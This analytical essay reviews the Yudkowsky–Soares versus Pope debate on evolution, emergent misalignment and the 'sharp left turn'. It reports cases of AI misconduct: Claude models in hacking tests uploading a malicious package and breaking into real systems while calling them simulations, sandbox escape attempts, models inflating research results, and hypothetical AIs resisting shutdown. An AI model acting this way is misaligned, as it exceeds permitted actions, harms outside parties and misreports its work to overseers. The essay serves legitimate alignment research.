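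But while developers choose the examples and the scoring, gradient descent determines which weights change. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent tends to make the easiest change that helps immediately. Squirrels store nuts because they have an urge to, not because they plan to survive the winter and reproduce. Similarly, training often rewarded chatbots for flattering people, and some acquired what looks like an impulse to flatter. They kept flattering even when a user was losing touch with reality. A model can have an accurate concept of what is good for the user without that concept controlling its behavior.

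Pope illustrates the second premise with ice cream, which did not exist in the ancestral environment, so selection could not have removed the taste for it. Developers who notice a similar problem can stop rewarding the behavior. Pope concedes that this isn't easy, because nobody knows exactly what a reward model rewards.

In his chat with Alexander, Yudkowsky accepted a limited version of this premise. Alexander asked about an AI trained to reach achievements in the video game Minecraft. Yudkowsky replied that if the AI kept playing in the same kind of world, any tendency that worked against the achievements would probably have shown up in training, and gradient descent would have removed it. This could work even for a fairly general AI if its mistakes in training harmed nobody, the loss captured everything the developers wanted, and the system stayed at or below human-level intelligence.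 Yudkowsky does not think any task capable of protecting the world from other AIs meets these conditions.

Much therefore depends on how far the important situations differ from the training cases. Developers can add only cases they have thought of, and they can't safely give a model a real chance to escape human control to see what it does.

Pope also denies that the human example shows a trained mind meeting new conditions. A person who grows up with ice cream has a new brain that learns in a new environment, whereas the concern about AI is that one trained model will behave differently after release. Pope is right about the brain, but the reward circuits it inherits evolved in the old environment and now operate in the new one. A reward model is in much the same position when it has to score replies unlike any in its training data.

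For the third premise, Pope argues that developers' success at instilling a behavior roughly follows the amount of data that demonstrates it. Human writing contains many examples of people being kind and following instructions, but almost none of anyone duplicating a strawberry cell by cell, the task Yudkowsky uses to illustrate how hard alignment is.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the same data can fit more than one goal. Suppose a model is trained on human ratings of how helpful its answers are. When the ratings are accurate, a model that tries to help and a model that seeks approval earn the same score. Training can distinguish them only when the ratings are inaccurate, and in those cases it favors the model that seeks approval.

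Children face a similar ambiguity when they learn not to steal. Alexander suggested that a five-year-old is so bad at judging when they will get caught that "don't steal if you'll get caught" keeps failing, so the child settles on "never steal" and never revisits the question. On this account, children could learn honesty without any inborn morality. Yudkowsky thought something like this could happen with an arbitrary rule about pressing buttons, but that people have many inborn dispositions about stealing and getting caught. Even if Alexander is right, a model might not keep the honest rule, because training continues after the model becomes good at deception and would reward any deception the graders missed.

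In a podcast interview, Yudkowsky said that natural selection had a kind of advantage over gradient descent, because the genome's narrow information channel led it to simpler solutions. Many internal arrangements could produce the same good behavior in training, and there is no particular reason to expect gradient descent to arrive at the one that a compact genome and a childhood produced. Pope replied that gradient descent is already strongly biased toward simple solutions, and that the more important difference is that evolution designed a learner, while gradient descent shapes what has been learned.

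Both could be right, since a simple solution isn't necessarily a humane one. The simulated cheetah ran normally under compression only because the intended gait happened to be easy to encode. What is easy to encode in a pretrained network depends on what the network has already learned. Switching to a character it can already imitate might take very few weights, whereas building one from nothing might take millions.

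### Selective breeding

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to natural selection, because developers keep adjusting a system until it behaves as they want without knowing what produces the behavior. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes animal breeding as a better comparison. Breeders choose which traits to select for and can change their choice when they dislike the result. Developers similarly choose the training text, tasks and rewards. Christiano suggests that if humans were bred for friendliness, and the smartest of the friendly ones ran the breeding program carefully, the program might keep working far beyond current human abilities.

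Comparing training to breeding also changes the standard of success. Pugs would do badly in the wild, but people bred them as companions. If breeding is the right model, we should judge an AI by how well it behaves in the conditions its developers prepared it for, and its failure to pursue reward everywhere is not a defect.

Dogs are a fairly encouraging example, since most are safe to live with, but they are less encouraging as a forecast for superhuman AI. A breeder selects on behavior and cannot directly observe why a dog behaves well. A dog far more intelligent than its owner might also decide it would prefer a more attentive owner.

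Breeding also works through a genome. Each puppy grows from a compact code and spends months learning among people and other dogs. Breeders probably adjusted social drives that wolves already had, much as a few mutations lengthen a mouse's burrow. Dogs therefore show what deliberate selection can do when suitable mechanisms already exist. A language model has no period of development like a puppy's, and any comparable mechanisms have to come from training, so dogs don't show what gradient descent will do in one.

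### Narrow lessons that spread

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on one kind of bad behavior can change how it behaves in general. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that they discovered it by accident.

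Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether the effect was specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field, they trained one copy of GPT-4o on correct answers, one on obviously wrong answers and one on subtly wrong answers. They then asked the models 44 unrelated questions and counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

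Training on wrong answers in any of the fields caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model that had learned to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests also became broadly misaligned, so the new training was not simply undoing earlier safety training.

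To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. Each feature corresponds to a direction v in the space of possible activity. They picked out the 1,000 features, of about 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, and tested each by adding it to the model's activity h:

h(new) = h + s · v

The number s sets the strength and sign of the change. One feature, labeled a "toxic persona", controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

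*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether such a structure exists before the bad training begins. In a model with 14 billion weights, Nadaf identified a small set of persona-related directions and blocked them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Blocking an equal number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of its answers.

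These experiments complicate Pope's third premise. A model learns from human writing about villains as well as decent people, and fine-tuning it on a small amount of bad advice can apparently make it act like one of the villains. However, Nadaf's model had already been through post-training, so the structure may not have come from pretraining. Blocking that structure also removed the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so the experiment did not separate that behavior from the broader change.

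### Why the narrow solution loses

A model could in principle learn to give bad advice about cars and still behave well otherwise. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* cites a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than this narrow kind. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer one narrow fine-tuning run toward a different solution by changing its learning schedule. They found no strong run that stayed better aligned overall while fitting the training data equally well.

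*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found a regular relationship between how much a model misbehaves in the trained field and how much it misbehaves elsewhere. If p is the rate in the trained field, q the rate in another field and Φ⁻¹ the function that converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(q) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(p).

With made-up values of a = −1 and b = 1, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 16 percent of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84 percent, the home-repair rate would rise to 50 percent. When fine-tuning could change every layer, adjusting the usual training settings generally reduced the spread only if it also reduced the intended learning. Training only the last three layers could preserve the intended learning without the spread.

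This partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because a narrow solution existed and ordinary training did not find it. But their book also suggests that a powerful AI's preferences might be chaotic enough for two training runs to give different results, and these experiments look much more orderly. Wrong answers in different fields activated the same features in GPT-4o, and the spread followed a line that researchers could measure. However, the runs that Zhang and colleagues compared started from the same pretrained network, so they are little evidence about whether separately pretrained networks would acquire the same values.

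Some of the apparent breadth may also come from how researchers measure it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of bad behavior in eight models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall scores often behaved badly in different ways, and the usual tests can count a loss of ability as malice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to minor details of the training data. A few good examples seemed to correct the misaligned models almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to restore a model trained on insecure code. The spread is well established, since many groups have reproduced it, but it is much less certain how deep or lasting the change is.

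### How small a change is enough

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. They gave o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, higher scores for wrong answers in four fields. A score contains far less information than a written answer, yet the misalignment again spread to unrelated questions. Some of the resulting models began to describe themselves in their reasoning as a different character, such as a "bad boy". Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

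Their experiment with the toxic persona also shows how little is needed to make a normal model misaligned. Once they had found the direction, they only had to change one number, the strength s. But finding the direction required searching a large set of features, so the whole procedure took much more information than that one number contains.

Researchers can also limit how many numbers training may change. An adapter is a small addition to a network whose original weights stay frozen. For a table of weights with d rows and k columns, the smallest adapter of the usual kind has d + k trainable numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, that is 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. *An Emergent Mirage* produced misalignment both with a single adapter and with adapters throughout the network.

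The 13 numbers that improved a model's math were a more extreme case. Morris and colleagues obtained so small an adapter by building it from the model's existing weights:

W(new) = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V come from a standard way of breaking the weight table W into its main components, and each P is a fixed table of random numbers. Training changes only the values v₁, v₂ and so on, which many weight tables can share.

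Training 196 numbers raised the same model's average on six math tests from 40.3 to 53.2 percent, and training every weight raised it to 55.2 percent. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come close to their best score. Alibaba's Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Meta's Llama models, perhaps because their pretraining data differed. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already had the knowledge and mainly had to change their style, for example by writing longer solutions.

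The experiments covered only math, so the trend may not extend to values. If it does, larger models will be easier to correct and to corrupt. A developer could then install a disposition with a tiny adjustment, but would still have to find out which other behaviors came with it.

### Good conduct spreads too

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether beneficial traits spread in the same way. They described 15 traits, including honesty about uncertainty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model turned these descriptions into difficult conversations in 12 fields, with criteria for judging the replies. The researchers then trained two models with the same amount of computing, one on ordinary reinforcement learning data alone and the other with the new conversations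 making up 5 percent of its data.

The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had designed or that OpenAI already used for other purposes. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

A stricter experiment limited the 5 percent to conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests in other areas. One of these tests measures how well the model avoids cheating on programming tasks that it can't complete honestly. The score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, so the model cheated less than before but still cheated a great deal.

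The beneficial training also made models harder to corrupt. After further fine-tuning on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, a model that had received it kept more of its good conduct than the comparison model. Pope's second premise is therefore less demanding than it first seems, since developers may not have to anticipate every case if good conduct in one area carries over to others. But the carryover is incomplete, and nearly all of these tests use situations that researchers can already imagine and grade.

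### Test tasks pursued into real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were working on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player looks for hidden information on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The seven runs involved each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

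In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked a password that Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's live database.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed that the internet it had reached was a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognized the evidence as real after only about 1 percent of its actions.

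Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with changes. When stronger signs that the network was real appeared just before the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. It still acted outside its test environment in about 45 percent, the same share as before. Only an unambiguous message that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped it in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

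The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system fell from about 69 to 23 percent, and a firmer instruction reduced it to zero. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but the command to give up didn't work.

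Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. It attributes the incidents, which caused real harm, to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

Anthropic also simulated the situation. One simulation measured how often models took at least one severely harmful action in an exercise with no permitted solution. Another measured how often they tried to break out of a restricted environment, or sandbox, during ordinary technical work. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each behavior occurred.

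| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

The models' ranking differs quite a bit from column to column, so a single scale from aligned to misaligned would hide much of this variation. The rates in the hacking exercise are also hard to interpret, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and the models sometimes concluded, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

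Training may help explain why Mythos 5 so readily concluded that it was in a simulation. Many of its practice tasks really were simulations, and in about 0.025 percent of its reinforcement learning episodes it excused reckless or dishonest acts on those grounds. These excuses became less common as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that training consistently rewarded them.

Anthropic had also considered including tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, where the model earns reward only for accepting this. It released a version of Mythos 5 trained without them, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now regards this as a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, a checkpoint from midway through training averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and a version trained with more of these tasks 2.8.

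This is good evidence for Pope's second premise, since training on the relevant kind of case made the model behave better. It also supports the reply, because Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It learned of the problem only after the models had broken into real systems.

### Values compared with capabilities

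Emergent misalignment is evidence that values, like skills, can spread beyond the training cases. Models trained to give bad advice about cars became worse on subjects their training never mentioned, and training on health conversations made other models more honest about code. Dispositions spread very widely in these experiments, though not always in the direction developers wanted.

The hacking incidents come closer to a case of capabilities generalizing further than values. The skills that Mythos 5 had practiced worked on real systems, but its restraint depended on unambiguous warnings. Some values still carried over, since Opus 4.7 mostly respected a notice that denied it permission, and no model abandoned its assigned task for a goal of its own. Persistence, which developers normally want, carried over too strongly.

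None of these studies can establish whether skills or values generalize further, because they have no common scale. Researchers measure skills by counting successes, and values by counting bad replies to situations they chose for the purpose. A fairer comparison would be to teach a model a skill and a disposition from the same narrow data, then measure both in the same range of new situations.

The studies also don't show what a genomic bottleneck would have changed, because every model in them was a directly trained network. They are evidence against the simple expectation that networks without a bottleneck will learn a separate response for each case and have no general character. They also give a reason to doubt that a bottleneck would make values safer. "Give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice about cars and good advice about everything else", so a bottleneck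 that strengthened the preference for short rules could make a network generalize more broadly from narrow training.

An adapter with 13 numbers is not a genomic bottleneck either, because it limits only the final change, and the billions of weights underneath are copied in full. But adapters could help test part of the question. Researchers could teach models the same bad advice by training 13 numbers, a thousand, a million, or every weight, and compare how far it generalized once each model had learned the advice equally well. The closest experiment trained only the last three layers, but it changed which weights could change as well as how many.

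## The sharp left turn argument once the bottleneck is taken into account

Soares predicts a jump in capabilities as well as how far trained values will spread. Both predictions rely on the precedent of humans, who went from stone tools to moon landings with hardly any change to their genome. Pope thinks this precedent implies nothing about AI, because it is fully explained by the fact that what people learn in their lifetimes isn't written back into the genome.

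### A jump in capabilities and a failure of alignment

Soares expects that some team will eventually train an AI that masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, without training it specifically for its most impressive feats. Such a system could threaten the world more or less by itself. The precedent is humans, who use machines to far outperform every other animal in speed, altitude and cargo capacity.

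Soares compares good thinking to an "attractor well", a hollow that nearby things roll into. Very different tasks teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making plans, much as counting apples and counting coins teach the same arithmetic. But the lessons leave open what the system will use them for. A capable planner chooses the action a that maximizes

E[U | a],

the expected value of its goal U if it takes that action. Better predictions help whatever U is. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky's version of the point. Reality corrects a false belief, because plans that rely on it fail, but it doesn't correct a goal that merely differs from what the designers wanted.

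Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to follow goals stated in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities spread far beyond its training. It keeps the habit of not fooling itself about bad outcomes, because accurate beliefs are useful to it, but loses its willingness to be shut down, because staying on helps it reach nearly any goal.

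The sharp left turn argument claims that capabilities will jump and that alignment will fail to keep up. Either claim could be true without the other. In a follow-up, Soares adds that the jump will probably break alignment that had worked until then.

Soares argues that a chatbot's good answers to moral questions don't count against the alignment claim. In his analogy, chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that is no reason to expect enhanced chimps to give up hunger for genetic fitness more readily than enhanced squirrels would. He concedes that most of the early evidence he expects has already arrived, so people who are skeptical now may stay skeptical until it is too late. That makes the alignment claim hard to test on current models. The capability claim is easier to examine because it depends on what caused the human jump.

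### Pope's account of the human jump

Pope argues that in most species, each generation learns a great deal, but nearly all of that learning is lost when the generation dies. Only a slight change in the mix of genomes remains. Human culture let part of each generation's learning survive, and learning within a lifetime is vastly faster than selection.

A 20-year generation lasts

20 × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds.

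If a brain takes one learning step per second, the inner loop takes some 630 million steps for each step of the outer loop. Pope assumes two per second, or about 1.2 billion. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, that leaves

1.2 × 10⁹ ÷ 10⁴ = 120,000

steps' worth of learning per generation, so culture would advance around 100,000 times faster than evolution.

This calculation treats a brain's learning step as worth at least as much as a whole generation of selection. Counting bits gives a less certain answer. Suppose each step stores one bit and culture again keeps a ten-thousandth of those bits, or about 120,000 per generation. That is 60,000 times the 2 bits that selection among four offspring can supply, but only 200 times the 600 bits in Hledík and colleagues' example of weak selection in a large population. However, the 600 bits describe a whole population,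 whose members would together learn more than one person does. Culture supplies far more bits than selection in both comparisons, but nobody can say exactly how many times more.

The timing also supports Pope. People began farming about 12,000 years ago, or 480 generations of 25 years. Since then, selection could have added 960 bits to the genome at 2 bits per generation, or 36 kilobytes at 600 bits per generation. Neither amount could plausibly account for writing, engines and medicine.

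AI developers don't throw away what a network learned in training, so Pope sees no comparable loss for AI to recover. To repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, a developer would have to:

1. deliberately build an inner learner whose own training objective leaves out human values;
2. give it roughly billions of times more optimization than the outer process that designs it;
3. let it run without supervision or correction.

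Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this, because it would be dangerous and waste computing power. In one well-known method with two nested loops, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

Developers do often train new models from scratch, which looks like a loss of the kind that death causes. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times the computing power of the last. If the multiple is g, perfect reuse of all earlier runs would add

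1/g + 1/g² + 1/g³ + … = 1/(g − 1)

of the new model's computing power. For g = 10 that is 11 percent, and for g = 3 it is half. Neither would produce anything like the human jump.

### How much one precedent can prove

Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because its mad owners use landmines as hubcaps. He argues that other carmakers can learn nothing about their own cars from these explosions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) objects that if such a company had built the world's best-selling cars, that would be worth knowing about companies in general.

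The disagreement fits into Bayes' rule. Let J be the human jump, and let G be the hypothesis that powerful optimization generally produces such jumps. Then

odds of G after seeing J = prior odds of G × P(J | G) / P(J | not G).

Both sides can accept that P(J | G) is close to 1. In Pope's reading, Soares needs P(J | not G) to be close to 0, whereas Pope puts it close to 1, because the loss of learning at death would have led to a jump even if G were false. If a reader starts out giving G a 20 percent chance, the human case raises that to 83 percent if P(J | not G) is 0.05, and leaves it at 20 percent if P(J | not G) is 1. A reader who gives those two values equal weight should end up at about 32 percent.

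Mowshowitz argues against the extreme value with a thought experiment. If civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, and people consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would find this reassuring about AI. So observing the opposite should be at least a little worrying. Pope answers that such a world is close to impossible under any model of optimization he accepts. His answer is consistent, but it requires great confidence in one explanation of a unique event in prehistory.

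### Whether animals already had a way around death

Kulveit doubts that explanation. Animals pass on much without genes, through parental teaching, imitation, hormones in the womb, inherited microbes and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Kulveit argues that these "mirror neurons" give a young animal a high-capacity way to copy its parents. If passing on more learning would have helped animals so much, it is odd that they had the means to do it and did not evolve to use them.

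Pope replies that the channels in other species are roughly saturated, so they give every generation the same head start. Kulveit thinks mirror neurons could transmit more than animals use them to transmit, so the limit probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in the effort of learning more.

A small model helps to sort this out. Let K be what a generation knows by the end of its life, r the share of it that reaches the next generation, and L what each generation finds out for itself. Then

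K(next) = r · K + L,

and if r is below 1, knowledge levels off at L/(1 − r). With r = 0.5 it stops at twice what one generation can discover alone. At 0.9 it stops at ten times, and at 0.99 at a hundred times. If r reaches 1, it never stops. Saturated channels correspond to an r well below 1. But the model doesn't say why r is low, so a species could have a wide channel and still lose most of what it knows.

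The model also shows how a smooth change could have a sudden effect. Raising r from 0.90 to 0.99 makes a tenfold difference, while an equal rise from 0.50 to 0.59 makes little. Symbolic language might have caused a rise like the first by letting people state exactly what they knew. Kulveit gives a more extreme illustration, a fantasy world in which repeating one particular 128-bit string casts a spell that raises fitness by half. A species there could have all the channel capacity it needs and still lack the string. If human culture began with a discovery like that, the discovery caused the jump, and AI systems might make one too. Kulveit claims only that nobody understands the origin of culture well enough to rule this out.

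As Pope says, r is already 1 for copied weights. But it is usually near zero for what a model works out while people are using it, which Kulveit considers an obvious inefficiency. So the loss that held back other animals is absent from AI training but still occurs when models are used.

### Replies to the three conditions

Mowshowitz rejects each of Pope's conditions. He argues that an inner learner matters whether or not a developer created it deliberately. Its objective could include human values and still be bad enough if it got them slightly wrong. It only has to be better than the outer process at the things that matter, not billions of times more powerful. He adds that supervision could be present but ineffective. For example, natural selection still acts on cultures today, but it kept them closer to reproductive success when they changed slowly.

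In an earlier exchange, Byrnes suggested that the AI industry as a whole might meet the conditions. Companies launch many training runs, some with no mention of human values in the objective, and others copy whichever does best. This process is an outer loop billions of times weaker than the runs inside it, and some companies test for safety only when a run ends. Pope answered that no developer will suddenly get at least 100,000 times the computing power of its predecessors. Byrnes called this beside the point, because a better algorithm can make a run qualitatively different without extra hardware.

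Pope meant the list to describe only what would reproduce evolution's mechanism, a narrower claim than Mowshowitz took it to be. Pope accepts that AI could improve very fast by other routes, such as AI systems contributing to AI research or gathering their own new training data. Mowshowitz thinks both routes repeat what human culture did, since people also work out how to teach one another and prepare material for their children. In his view, progress that once took millennia, then centuries, then decades would take years and then months, which "seems like a sharp enough left turn" to him.

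Pope argues that rapid capability gains alone don't make a sharp left turn, because alignment also has to break. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects that in none of the 88 pairs will the advance ruin the method. Researchers can test this by picking a pair and trying it. Mowshowitz objects that the advances all came from models of roughly similar ability, whereas the prediction is that methods will fail at much higher ability. Both points are fair. The test could have gone badly, which would have been strong evidence for Soares, but we learn little from a pass about systems that can recognize and evade the methods.

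### Learning without a teacher

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but still expects something like the human jump because of autonomous learning. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, could also learn without new data, because the rules of chess always determine who won. Humans can do so even in fields that have no such rules for judging success.

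Byrnes says that a learner making open-ended progress has to generate ideas, select the good ones and build further ideas on those. Pope's account of culture deals mainly with how people generate and transmit ideas, which language models also do well. Byrnes thinks the models of early 2025 lacked a way to accumulate the results of selection. A model could notice a mistake in the middle of a conversation, but its weights stayed the same, so it couldn't drop the belief for good as a person can.

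Much of human selection relies on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. Discernment improves with practice. Byrnes contrasted human mathematicians with AI systems that depended on proof-checking software, but that contrast has weakened because AI has solved many famous open math problems in 2026. Mathematics has unusually clear standards of success, however, and Byrnes is more concerned with military strategy, business and philosophy, where feedback is slow or absent.

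He replaces evolution with a fictional demigod called Ev, who designs human brains and innate drives 100,000 years ago, tests them in Africa and then leaves. Ev stands for AI programmers, and a human lifetime stands for a training run. When Ev returns, she finds people with nuclear weapons, video games and drugs that suppress the appetite she gave them. They changed their surroundings without being given larger brains or better training data, so the drives she tested now operate in conditions she never imagined.

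Byrnes expects the sharp left turn to be the arrival of AI that keeps learning by itself, in any field. He thinks the turn will probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. He distinguishes this from AI that designs better AIs, which he compares to early humans breeding cleverer children. People did not get from stone tools to nuclear reactors that way.

In the story, people's abilities undoubtedly surprise Ev, but whether her alignment failed depends on what she wanted. Byrnes summarizes a reply by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who note that humans have not died out, still have children and may one day settle other planets. Ev may be fairly pleased if she wanted many descendants in some broad sense, but a medical technology that replaced DNA would be a catastrophe for her if she wanted strands of DNA in particular. Both goals would have led her to build the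 same ancient humans, so the humans could not have learned from the tests which one she had.

Others argue that alignment should generalize further than capabilities, because it is usually easier to say what one wants than to achieve it. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague but knows he is against making one, and an AI could learn that preference long before it had the relevant skill. He accepts this argument for an AI whose motivation to help is robust. He questions whether the motivation survives as the AI keeps acquiring new concepts and options, especially when it reflects on its own motives.

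The programmers have two advantages over Ev. They can watch the system while it runs, whereas she was away for 100,000 years, and they may be able to make a learned concept into a goal, which she could not. A commenter on the review argues that the bottleneck leaves a genome so little room that its rewards must respond to simple sensory cues, and that goals responding to concepts should hold up better in new conditions. The reading limit probably explains the genome's reliance on simple cues better than lack of room does. Byrnes grants that Ev is no precedent for fixing a learned concept as a permanent goal, but he takes little comfort from this because there is no precedent for its success either.

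### Long reasoning and lasting memory

Pope wrote in 2023, when most models answered without reasoning at length first. A commenter has since suggested that long chains of reasoning come close to meeting the three conditions. The reward for solving a math problem does not depend on human values, and developers rarely intervene while a model is writing. The ratio has also grown. If one graded attempt corresponds to one life and each token to one inner step, the attempts Ord described have more than 10,000 inner steps, and million-token attempts have a million. A human generation, at one step per second, still has 630 times as many steps as a million-token attempt.

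The comparison fails in other places. Training adjusts the weights using the tokens in the chain of thought, so it can reinforce a particular line of reasoning, while selection has no access to what an animal saw or learned. The next attempt also starts from a trained network that already has concepts of human values, not a newborn brain. Still, if the reward is only pass or fail, useful things a model discovers on the way to a wrong answer mostly disappear, as a rat's maps do.

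Agents that keep notes between tasks could save some of this. In the model of knowledge above, notes raise r for the learning that copied weights leave out. They are only worth keeping if the agent learns something from its experience. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported benchmark results suggesting that AI struggles to improve through repeated attempts at a complex board game. With an L that small, even a perfect memory would add little, but a better learner would benefit at once because the memory is already in place.

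### AI research as a counterpart of culture

AI research accumulates by design, because each improvement stays in the code for the next researcher. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that spent about two days on nanochat, a small program for training language models. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked and could be combined. Together they made training about 11 percent faster, or roughly half a percent per change. Karpathy said he had not found these improvements by hand.

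This is generation, selection and accumulation without a person in the loop. The selection was easy, though, because timing was enough to judge every change. If 20 of 700 trials succeed, each result conveys 0.19 bits on average and all of them together about 130 bits, as much as 65 generations of selection at 2 bits each. For scale, entrants in a public contest to train a GPT-2-class model quickly have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records since May 2024. Only four recent improvements are labelled as having had help from AI systems.

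Finding a new method is harder than tuning an old one. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked for a new post-training technique. They compared the results with a method humans had recently invented, unknown to both models, in which an AI teaches itself from its past mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after adjusting for its slower training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

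Both models reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores, although their transcripts show they recognized that this would inflate the results. With ordinary random variation, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's average. This bears directly on Byrnes's argument because a research culture that selected results this way would accumulate noise. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar weakness in another study, whose agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, rarely backtracked, and answered criticism by adding caveats to weak findings.

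In Owen and Bye's tests, newer models that already knew the human method also fell short of it, so models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. But Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast" and say that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

AI can accelerate research long before it can do all of it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated this inside Anthropic in 2026. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale that is a factor of

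2^0.8 ≈ 1.7,

so a year's progress would take about seven months. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, a doubling of the fastest sustained earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic had said only that it might do so imminently.

Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, changed their predictions in response. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human team and no AI. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50 percent chance of it happening before 2029.

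The two kinds of evidence are compatible. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments can double a lab's pace while people still decide which results to trust. Byrnes expected about this much. He found it reasonable to plan for tools that raise productivity by around 50 percent, but thought tenfold gains would need autonomous learning. But people's share of the decisions may be shrinking fast. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic says that humans now make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, though AI has yet to design its own successor without them.

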